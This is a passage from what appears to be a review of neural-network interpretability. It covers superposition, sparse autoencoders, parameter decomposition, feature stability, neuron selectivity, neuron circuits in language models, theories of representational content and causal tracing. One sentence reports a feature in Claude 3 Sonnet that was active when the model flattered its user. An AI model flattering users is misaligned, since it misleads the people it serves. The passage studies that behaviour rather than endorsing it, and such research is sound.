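When features 1 and 2 are active together, they reinforce each other because they are neighbours, and both are correctly read at full strength. Features 1 and 3 lie 144 degrees apart and partly cancel, so neither reading survives the subtraction. Feature 2, which lies between them, is read at 0.309 even though it is absent from the input. Both units still hold the correct values. Feature 2 active alone at 0.618 would produce the same activations, so no method of reading the units could tell the two cases apart.

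Five of the ten possible pairs fail this way. If each feature is independently active on 10% of inputs, one of those five pairs is active with no other features on about 3.6% of inputs. If each is active on 1%, the figure is 0.05%, which is why superposition is worthwhile when features are sparse.

Someone who examined the units one at a time would find nothing wrong, as Smolensky expected. But someone who knew the five directions could explain the mistake completely using two features and the angle between them, without referring to any particular unit, and could predict the other four pairs that fail. In a real network nobody chose the directions, so researchers have to find them before they can explain failures this way.

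### Sparse autoencoders

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains the reasoning behind the usual method for finding these directions. Superposition works only if few features are active at once, so researchers can look for a set of directions, only a few of which are needed to add up to any one pattern of activation. This mathematical problem is called sparse dictionary learning, and Bruno Olshausen and David Field studied it in the 1990s.

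A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such a set from records of the first network's activations. It has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the layer under study. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write its two steps as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The *encoder* turns the activations h into a list of feature strengths, z. The function σ sets negative values to 0, and in some versions it also sets all but the largest few to 0. The *decoder* multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results, plus a constant, to make ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Training minimises

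loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (penalty on z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the number and strength of active features, and the constant α sets the balance between the two terms. Versions that cap the number of active features don't need the penalty.

The procedure for reading the pentagon is already an encoder, with the five directions as its weights and −0.309 as each bias. Suppose a decoder uses the same directions, the penalty is the sum of the strengths, and α is 0.1. When feature 1 is active alone, the reconstruction is (0.691, 0), the squared error is 0.095 and the loss is 0.165. When features 1 and 3 are active and the encoder gives feature 2 instead, the squared error is again 0.095 but the loss is only 0.126, so the misreading scores better than the correct reading. A low loss means that a few directions reconstruct the activations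 well, but those directions can still be the wrong features for the input.

Training doesn't label the features, so researchers collect the passages of text that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. They then check whether the answer predicts which new passages will activate the feature. To test what the feature does, rather than what it responds to, they *steer* the model by adding the feature's direction to the activations, or strengthening it, and see whether the output changes to match.

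### Features in large models

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer transformer. They split its layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. One responded to Arabic script, and activating it made the model produce Arabic text. Another did the same for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Autoencoders trained on different models found mostly similar features, and features from different models resembled one another more than they resembled the neurons of their own model.

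The next year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then a leading commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The philosopher David Chalmers reviews their results in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025). Their largest autoencoder, trained on a middle layer, had 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable, although Claude itself interpreted them. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude constantly mentioned the bridge.

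Chalmers also points out weaknesses. Other bridges could activate the Golden Gate feature, and only just over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have their own feature. Another feature was active when the model flattered its user, but he notes that it might reflect a tendency to flatter rather than a concept of flattery. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how features affect one another in a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and used these features to diagnose some of its mistakes.

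Autoencoders miss part of what a layer contains, and the model's performance depends on that part. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on GPT-4 that replaced a single layer's activations with a reconstruction from 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training.

### Taking the weights apart

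Features describe a network's states, and they leave open how the weights produce those states. *Parameter decomposition* splits up the weights themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, write each weight matrix (the table of weights between two sets of units) as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, v, from its input and writes one direction, u, to its output.

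The linear associator shows why this is hard. Its weights, 11 and −2, are the sum of two stored memories, (3, 4) and (8, −6), but they are also the sum of (11, 0) and (0, −2). On the stored input (0.6, 0.8), only the first memory contributes to the output, whereas both alternative pieces contribute (6.6 and −1.6). On the other stored input, only the second memory contributes, but again both alternative pieces do. If the network receives only those two inputs, the original split uses fewer pieces per input, which is the kind of split Bushnaq and colleagues' method is designed to find. The inputs can therefore help determine how to divide the weights when the weights alone are not enough.

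The method also requires that switching off any combination of the pieces an input doesn't need, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. Training tests this with random combinations and with combinations optimised to disrupt the output as much as possible. Without this requirement, a decomposition could succeed by having one piece for every training example, which would make it a lookup table of answers that reveals nothing about how the network computes them.

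Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces available, about 10,000 were used, and each token needed 205 of them on average. Many had recognisable roles, such as one that was active on "and", "or" and "but". An attention block consists of several parallel parts called heads, and most of the pieces in these blocks ran across more than one head. The pair of pieces that directs attention to recent words had its greatest weight in one head but also worked through others, so tracing that behaviour to the one head would reveal only part of the mechanism.

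They also edited the model by hand. One piece was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". By changing only the direction it writes, they made the model much more likely to turn any emoticon into a surprised face, ":o". A small add-on to the same weight matrix, trained on 947 examples, produced the same change with fewer side effects. They acknowledge that they picked a favourable case.

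The decomposition is far from complete. With the unneeded pieces wholly or partly switched off, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8% to 27% of its training, depending on the method used to switch them off. A long enough search could also find combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal drastically changed the output.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) studies a much larger model, Qwen-3-8B. The same weights can be split in many ways, so the paper ties each piece to the activation features it reads or writes. This narrows the possible splits, but it makes the pieces only as trustworthy as the features.

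### Is there one correct list of features?

An investigator who traces a mistake to a feature assumes that the feature belongs to the network and not only to the autoencoder. If so, another autoencoder trained on the same activations should also find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired features across autoencoders and called a pair shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles.

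In Llama 3 8B, when each autoencoder had 131,000 features, only 30% were shared between them. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. Even among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way, but that its features should not be treated as a list of those the model "truly" uses.

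The features also change with the length of the list. When Bricken and colleagues increased theirs from 512 features to over 131,000, features split. One feature for base64, for example, became three with subtler roles. A related problem is absorption, in which a general feature stops responding wherever a more specific one applies. A feature for words that start with L may be inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. An investigator who relied on the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model had missed the first letter.

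Some meanings may need more than one dimension. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. One autoencoder might represent such a circle with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can reconstruct every point exactly, yet the two sets share no features by Paulo and Belrose's standard.

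Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a list of features is the right one. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations with only a modest loss of quality, but just 2% of its features closely matched those of the full version. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Sensible labels are also weak evidence, since Gerasimov and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders produce plausible features even from transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing.

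The result of a causal test can depend on how the investigator divides up the system, so causal tests alone don't settle the question. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give two descriptions of a circuit with four inputs. In the first, B₁ records whether the first two inputs are equal, B₂ records whether the last two are, and the output is on if B₁ and B₂ agree. In the second, D₁ is the same as B₁, D₂ records whether the two comparisons agree, and the output copies D₂.

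The values in either description determine the values in the other. But changing B₁ alone flips the output, while changing D₁ alone has no effect on it, because changing D₁ while holding D₂ fixed changes both B₁ and B₂. If the output is wrong, an investigator could blame the first comparison under one description and clear it under the other. Anyone who prefers one description has to justify it on other grounds, such as how well it predicts new cases.

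### How defenders reply

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, accept that autoencoders disagree but argue that a single correct list of features could still exist. They prove that if activations are sums of a few features from a fixed list, and the inputs combine those features in enough different ways, then that list is the only efficient one. Any shorter list that still describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many features on some inputs. They give the example of a person who always sees a tree beside a pavement and coins one word for both, which saves effort until the person has to describe a tree standing alone.

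Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the proof assumes such a list exists, so they tested what would follow if it did. A small autoencoder should find the most common features first, and larger ones should find them again. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in a list of 4,096 reappeared in every longer list. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. The overlap was at most 15% with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for finding directions.

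Their theory also implies that splitting should be temporary. In the smallest autoencoder for one of the models, a single feature covered nearly all the tested words that began with "a". In a larger one, narrower features for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of those words instead, and in still larger ones, the general feature's coverage recovered. The drop in coverage disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller autoencoders use more features at a time. Much of the splitting may therefore come from limiting too tightly how many features can be active at once.

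Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, to study the features that fail to reappear. Most features came back either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average chance of reappearing was about 75%. Removing the unstable features did far less damage to the model than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface details, such as fragments of words.

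The individual unstable directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space each time. The weekday circle would behave this way, with a fixed region and an arbitrary choice of directions inside it. An investigator might then have good reason to trace a mistake to the region, but not to any one direction in it.

Parameter decomposition may avoid splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues raised the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The activation-based methods they tested kept using nearly every available feature. Parameter decomposition's ablation tests penalise a narrow piece that duplicates part of a broader one, because switching it on at the wrong time would distort the output.

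The defenders' best figures come from GPT-2, embedding models and a model with 67 million parameters. In Paulo and Belrose's study, Llama 3 8B was the largest model and had the lowest overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, reports that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across random starts. Frequent features with clear meanings tend to be stable, while rare ones vary a lot. This is a problem for diagnosis, because an unusual mistake may well involve a rare feature.

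Even if every autoencoder produced the same list, people could still disagree about what its entries mean. Similarly, Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that when two models organise information in the same way, this alone doesn't establish what either represents.

### Concepts and propositions

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find part of the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues said would undermine their argument. The code's items overlap in the same units, an observer can read many of them, and steering shows that at least some affect what the model does. Ramsey and colleagues had asked their critics to show that such a code was likely, and the critics can now do so for concepts.

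The argument was about propositions, though, such as "dogs have fur". Chalmers observes that autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts. Features for dogs and for fur could both be active when a model reads that dogs have fur, that dogs have no fur, or that a fur coat frightened a dog. He thinks there cannot be a separate feature for every proposition, so a model must have some way of combining concepts. He mentions as one lead the work of Feng and colleagues (2024), who trained probes to detect which names a model had linked to which countries. With these probes they could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only for kinds of statement they had chosen in advance.

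Features also last no longer than the state they are part of, and Ramsey and colleagues had already rejected brief patterns of activation as candidates for beliefs. A lasting belief would have to be in the weights, which parameter decomposition breaks into pieces. These pieces are closer to what Ramsey and colleagues had in mind, because they persist and an investigator can estimate which ones were needed for an answer. But the pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues describe do things such as attend to recent words or recognise the start of an emoticon, and none of them stores a proposition that an engineer could remove while leaving the others in place.

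So the code found so far does not refute Ramsey and colleagues, although it shows that contents can share units and still be readable. It bears more directly on Smolensky's claim, which was about any "state or state component", because a direction is a component of a state just as a single unit's activation is. If a wrong answer depends on one direction, and other autoencoders also find that direction, an investigator can trace the failure to a state component even when no single unit caused it.

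## Does a unit that responds to one thing stand for that thing?

Localists expect some single units to stand for single things, and much of their evidence consists of units that respond selectively. Suppose a unit in an image-recognition network is highly active for pictures of butterflies and rarely active for anything else. Its activation *correlates* with butterflies, but the network may not *use* it to recognise them, since later layers may ignore it. Even if they do use it, the unit's *content*, meaning what it stands for, could be orange wings rather than butterflies. Anyone tracing a mistake needs to know the content, because if the unit activates for a kite with orange wings, that is an error only if the unit stands for butterflies.

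### How researchers read a unit

The oldest method of finding what a unit stands for is to look at its weights. In the family-tree network of Rumelhart and colleagues, each person had their own input unit, so each of the six hidden units had 24 weights, one per person. If the weights from English people have one sign and those from Italians the other, the hidden unit separates the nationalities. This worked because the researchers knew what every input unit meant. In the next layer, the weights come from hidden units whose meanings nobody has worked out yet. A large weight can also mislead if the unit feeding it is rarely active.

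In the 1990s, Berkeley and colleagues drew a density plot for each hidden unit. Each dot in the plot represents one input. Its horizontal position shows the activation that input causes, and its height is arbitrary, to keep the dots apart. In some units the dots fall into bands, and the inputs in a band share a property. The plot includes weak responses, which most other methods leave out. But a researcher still has to name the shared property, and the inputs in a band may share several.

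Researchers with a million images can save time by looking only at the ones that excite a unit most. In 2015, Bolei Zhou and colleagues took the top 60 images for each unit and asked people what the important parts showed. If 50 of the 60 showed lamps, the unit scored 50/60, or 0.83, and they called any unit above 0.75 an object detector. This score leaves out all the other images, including the lamps that left the unit inactive. A unit's top examples also depend on the collection they are drawn from. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in the language model BERT could seem to have one clear meaning on one set of sentences and a different one on another.

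Researchers can also synthesise an ideal input, a method called activation maximisation. If φ(x) is the unit's activation for image x, they look for

x* = the x that makes φ(x) as large as possible

One way to find an image that strongly activates a unit is to start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Without restrictions, this tends to produce noisy, unrecognisable pictures, so newer versions search only among images that a second, image-generating network can produce. These pictures are more realistic, but some of the realism comes from the second network.

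Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, showed volunteers sets of such pictures from AlexNet, an influential 2012 image-recognition network, and asked whether each set had an object in common. At least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object in fewer than 5% of the sets from two hidden layers, compared with 59% of the sets from the output layer. Even when volunteers agreed on an object for a hidden unit, it matched the category of the photograph that most activated the unit only about a quarter to a third of the time.

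Network Dissection compares the area of an image where a unit is active with areas that people have labelled, such as "bus" or "red". It divides the number of pixels in both areas by the number in either, and counts the unit as a detector if this ratio is above 0.04. This threshold is low enough that a unit active over 100 pixels would count as a bus detector if the bus also covered 100 pixels and the two areas shared only eight, since 8/192 is about 0.042.

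The newest method uses a language model to write the explanation. In a 2023 project at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote explanations for the neurons of GPT-2, and the researchers scored each explanation by how well it accounted for the neuron's activations. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation for only 1.7% of neurons (5,203 of 307,000). At the time, this was taken as strong evidence that single neurons are hard to interpret.

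Explanations have improved a lot since then. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to experiment on neurons in a 35-billion-parameter model and then describe them. Using only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that excited the neuron more than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. However, a description that is too broad can still do well against random text. "Flowers" would pick out most passages that excite a neuron for roses. Simulating the neuron token by token is a harder test. When Tigges and colleagues replaced strong activations with simulated ones, they undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

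All these methods need a comparison with a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found regions that apparently responded to emotion, because they had not corrected for the number of tests they ran.

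### Measures that disagree

Researchers who want a number for a unit's selectivity have several measures to choose from. *Precision* is Zhou's measure, the share of a unit's most exciting inputs that belong to one category. *Class-conditional mean activation selectivity*, or CCMAS, compares the unit's average activation for the category, μ_A, with its average for everything else, μ_other:

CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other)

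Localists use a stricter standard, *full separation*, which requires every member of the category to activate the unit more than any non-member does. Here are three invented units tested on 20 images, four of which show butterflies.

| Unit | Activations for the 4 butterflies | Activations for the 16 other images | Precision (top two images) | CCMAS | Full separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 10, 0, 0 | all 1 | 1 | 0.67 | No |
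| Y | all 6 | all 5 | 1 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Z | all 9 | 10, 10, and fourteen 0s | 0 | 0.76 | No |

Unit X has perfect precision but does not activate for half of the butterflies. Unit Z has the highest CCMAS, although neither of the two images that activate it most is a butterfly. Unit Y has a CCMAS near zero, yet it is the only one of the three that identifies butterflies without error, since a later unit can detect them just by applying a threshold of 5.5 to Y's activation.

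Gale and colleagues found disagreements like these throughout AlexNet. Of the 2,239 units they examined in one layer, 1,487 had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. None of the 5,210 units they examined in three hidden layers fully separated any category from the others. They also measured the share of a category's members that excite a unit more than any non-member does. The highest share in the sample was 8%, for Monarch butterflies, although the unit had a precision of 0.97 and a CCMAS of 0.9.

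Another unit shows where the high scores come from. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 were Monarchs, so it counts as a Monarch detector by Zhou's standard. But the collection contained 1,241 Monarchs, and 72 did not activate the unit at all. A threshold low enough to include most of the Monarchs also includes so many other images that about 99% of the images above it are not Monarchs.

That last figure makes the unit look worse than it is, because only about one image in 580 was a Monarch. A unit that wrongly responded to just 1% of the other images would still have nearly six false alarms for every Monarch in the collection. The unit can't identify a Monarch alone, but it carries information about Monarchs that a later layer could combine with information from other units. Gale and colleagues suggest that it responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than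 in other things.

They also looked at the units with the best Network Dissection scores for buses in three networks. None came near Zhou's precision threshold of 0.75, and one had a precision of zero.

### Where fully separate units do appear

Some ordinary networks learn units that meet the localists' standard. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained networks with one hidden layer to sort 500 binary patterns, each 500 bits long, into ten categories. Members of a category shared a block of ones and were otherwise random. The output for each category was a pattern over 50 units, so the task did not require a localist code. After training, usually up to 10% of the hidden units each fully separated one category from the rest.

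When Gale and colleagues randomly switched off bits in the shared block, localist units became rarer, and they disappeared once about 40% of the bits were off. They also nearly disappeared when the output layer had one unit per category, which suggests that localist output units make localist hidden units unnecessary.

*Dropout*, a training technique that switches off a random share of the hidden units at each step, had the opposite effect at high levels. The average network had 18 localist units without dropout, 35 with 70% dropout and 74 with 90%. This is surprising, since tolerance of damage is supposed to be the main strength of distributed codes. Gale and colleagues explain that 20% dropout removes a fifth of the information in a fully distributed code every time, while a single localist unit loses everything one time in five and is otherwise untouched. Spare copies of the unit cover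 most of those losses. But the average barely changed at the 20% to 50% dropout that engineers normally use, so this effect may not matter much in practice.

They predicted from these results that localist units might appear in the middle and higher layers of deep networks, but not in the last hidden layer. The AlexNet study two years later found none in any of the three layers it covered. The small networks could identify a category by a block of bits common to all its members, but photographs of butterflies share no feature that is as easy to use.

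### Removing selective units

None of these measures shows whether the network uses a unit. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues removed units from image-recognition networks and found that those with a high CCMAS were not especially important to performance. They warned that studying highly selective units could mislead people about how networks work. Later that year, Zhou and colleagues reported that removing the most selective units tended to harm recognition of the category each unit responded to most, more than it harmed recognition of other categories.

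The two findings are compatible. Removing a unit that is indispensable for only one of 1,000 equally common categories would lower a network's overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so researchers who record only overall accuracy would conclude that the unit does nothing. Morcos and colleagues also chose their units by CCMAS, which gives high scores to many units that are poor at identifying anything. Their result is therefore stronger evidence about that measure than about units that fully separate a category. However, one of the most selective units in Bowers's memory networks was also dispensable.

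The best-known selective unit in a language model is the "sentiment neuron". In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a unit whose activation tracked whether the review was favourable. When they fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network generated favourable or unfavourable reviews, so the unit could affect the output. In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest showed that a classifier could judge sentiment almost as well without that unit, and better with 100 randomly chosen units than with the sentiment neuron alone. Information about sentiment was therefore present in many units, but their test, like any probe, could not show which of them the network itself used.

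### Small groups of neurons in language models

For several years, most researchers took results like these as reasons to study directions instead of single neurons. That changed with *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, first released in November 2025. The paper compared *circuits* made of neurons with circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. A circuit is a set of parts that together account for some behaviour, in this case choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject.

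To test a circuit, they fixed every neuron outside it at its average activation and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb:

faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with no neurons) / (preference of the whole model − preference with no neurons)

"No neurons" means that all of them are fixed at their averages. If the preference is 5 in the whole model, 1 with no neurons and 4.6 with the circuit, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. A second test removes the circuit and keeps everything else, which should bring the preference down to the level with no neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons did nearly perfectly on both tests. That is as compact as the circuits built from autoencoder features, and it doesn't require training a second network.

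Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because researchers measured neurons at the output of the feed-forward block, where the contributions of all its neurons are already mixed. Measuring the activations before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the rest of the gap with autoencoders.

Arora and colleagues also examined how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the group for the concept of a state did not alter the top answer, so the descriptions of its neurons suggested a bigger role than the test confirmed.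 One neuron in the capital group had a surprisingly large effect. Changing its activation alone made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of the 50 questions.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched ten million pieces of text for groups of neurons that were repeatedly influential together, without choosing the behaviours in advance. They then tested each group by removing it and by keeping it while removing almost all the other neurons in the same layers. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the word after "an" begin with a vowel. Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally continues with "essential", but it continues with "crucial" when the six neurons are removed.

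They then switched off nearly all the other neurons in those six layers and removed the six neurons in every combination. The table gives the average change in the model's predictions as a KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

| Neurons removed from the group | Change in predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest and one particular partner | 0.65 |
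| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron can perform most of the group's function alone, with a change of only 0.68 when it is the only one left. Yet removing it from the full group has almost no effect, because the others compensate. As with the critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, removing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that none of the six matters. Not all groups compensate this well. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the change from 0.05 to 7.37.

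Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the work of at least one layer on 10.3% of new texts, compared with 3% for randomly shuffled groups. The largest class of these groups handles common phrases such as "each other". The method may have missed many groups because it covers only the last token of each text.

### Are the neurons clean?

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had started the OpenAI project that arrived at 1.7%, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, once positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks researchers misread much of the evidence for neurons with unrelated meanings. In his account, a neuron grows new responses out of old ones during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy",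 then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". These responses look like an arbitrary mixture only to someone who has not seen the intermediate step.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it, and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. These choices make the figure hard to compare with the earlier 1.7%, which came from a different model and test.

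Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, made some of the measurements on a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role far more important than their others.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Arora and colleagues' figure of 200 is much lower because their circuit only has to choose between two forms of a verb, while these neurons have to preserve the model's predictions on ordinary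 text. Even if every neuron had one clear function, explaining a whole prediction might require considering a very large number of neurons.

Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), notes that a main purpose of interpretability research is to explain harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Neurons that are easy to interpret on ordinary text may be harder to interpret on the unusual inputs that cause such behaviour, much as the BERT neurons seemed to change meaning between datasets.

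Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that researchers had paid too much attention to what makes a neuron fire and too little to what it adds to the model's running vector. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also for the writer of the Gospel of John. The two subjects are unrelated, and the automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name they share, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

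These findings help the localists by refuting the view that single units in large networks are meaningless, which was the usual reason for dismissing localism. But researchers in the new studies start from a neuron and work out what it does, whereas Page's definition starts from a type of thing and requires a unit for every familiar example, so a neuron for Colorado is not evidence that every state has one. The John neuron is a good candidate for a localist unit if the items are names, but not if they are people. And most of the behaviours that researchers have traced depend on a distributed code, though one with few enough parts to list: a group of six to a few hundred neurons that partly substitute for one another.

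In the post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons they had selected detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. So a readable neuron often holds only part of what the model represents about a category.

Engineers can also train a model to be easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Their circuits often contain neurons that match natural concepts, though the models are somewhat less capable. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but argues that the procedure for extracting these circuits can misrepresent the model. The procedure removes everything not needed for a task and leaves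 a small network that can do it, but the full model may have been doing the task another way.

### What would fix a unit's content?

A unit that passes every test of use could still stand for any of several things. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised this problem for minds. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. People would call the second case a mistake. But the state correlates even better with "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and if that is what it represents, there was no mistake. Landau and Keren use this *disjunction problem* to argue that no amount of correlation can establish what a network's state represents. They also cite a proof that chance correlations between activations and properties become more numerous as models grow, so larger networks will contain more units that seem to match some property.

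In one family of answers, held by philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it has that function because of how the system developed. If a state exists because it helped animals respond to dogs, then it represents dogs, and it is wrong when a horse triggers it. Evolution did not shape artificial networks, but Nicholas Shea allows that learning from success and failure can also give a state its function. On that view, the highly selective unit that Martin found in an untrained network represented nothing.

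If content depends on history, a network whose random weights happened to match a trained network's exactly would behave identically, but only the trained network's states would have content. Shea accepts the equivalent conclusion about a human being created by a chance lightning strike, and adds that such a being would acquire content as it learned from its surroundings. Readers who find this implausible can rely on a unit's present causes and effects instead, but they then need another way to distinguish errors from correct responses.

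Correlation, use and content therefore require different evidence. To show that a unit correlates with a category, researchers have to record it over a wide range of inputs, including many from outside the category, and compare the results with those from an untrained network. To show that the network uses the unit, they have to change it inside the working network and watch the outputs that concern the category. When one unit may compensate for another, they have to change them in combination. To establish the unit's content, they also need to know which property of the input the rest of the network relies on it to track. Geiger and colleagues similarly say that content depends on a state's causes, its effects and the procedure it is part of.

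The six neurons for "an" show how hard the last step can be. They have almost no influence unless the latest word is "an", and they then raise the probability of words that begin with a vowel. Their content could be "the last word was 'an'" or "the next word begins with a vowel". In correctly written text the two nearly always go together, so training gave little reason to prefer one reading. If the neurons fire when a writer types "an" by mistake before "dog", their content is true on the first reading and false on the second. Their effect on later words favours the second reading, at least for philosophers who think a state's content depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

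Functional accounts also offer a reply to Smolensky, who judged a state's accuracy by the success of the whole system. They too rely on the system's success, but over many cases rather than in the present one. If that record establishes that a unit's job is to indicate butterflies, an investigator can call the unit wrong when it responds to a kite, even if the rest of the network corrects the error and gives the right answer. This requires the unit to have an identifiable job, but for most units in large networks, researchers have so far tested only when they fire and what changes when they are removed.

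## Can one stored fact be changed without disturbing the rest?

If networks have the hidden code that critics of Ramsey and colleagues proposed, an expert should be able to erase one fact and leave the rest intact, as when deleting a sentence in a word processor. Researchers now attempt something similar with language models, called *knowledge editing*. They change a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact, then check its other answers. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) tests whether changing one belief also changes the beliefs that follow from it, and whether it wrongly changes unrelated ones.

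### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They treated each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Eiffel Tower", "is in the city of" and "Paris". Their method, *causal tracing*, is a form of patching that uses three kinds of run.

On the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and predicts "Paris", and the researchers save its running vector at every token and layer. On the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" before the first layer. The model can then no longer tell which building the sentence is about, so "Paris" becomes much less likely. On the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and let the later layers continue from there. The effect of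 that state is

effect = P(Paris, one state restored) − P(Paris, corrupted)

Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 on the clean run, 0.1 on the corrupted run, and 0.5 on the corrupted run with one state restored. Restoring that state has an effect of 0.4, which is half of the 0.8 drop caused by the noise. Repeating the restoration for every token and layer produces a map of how much each state affects the prediction.

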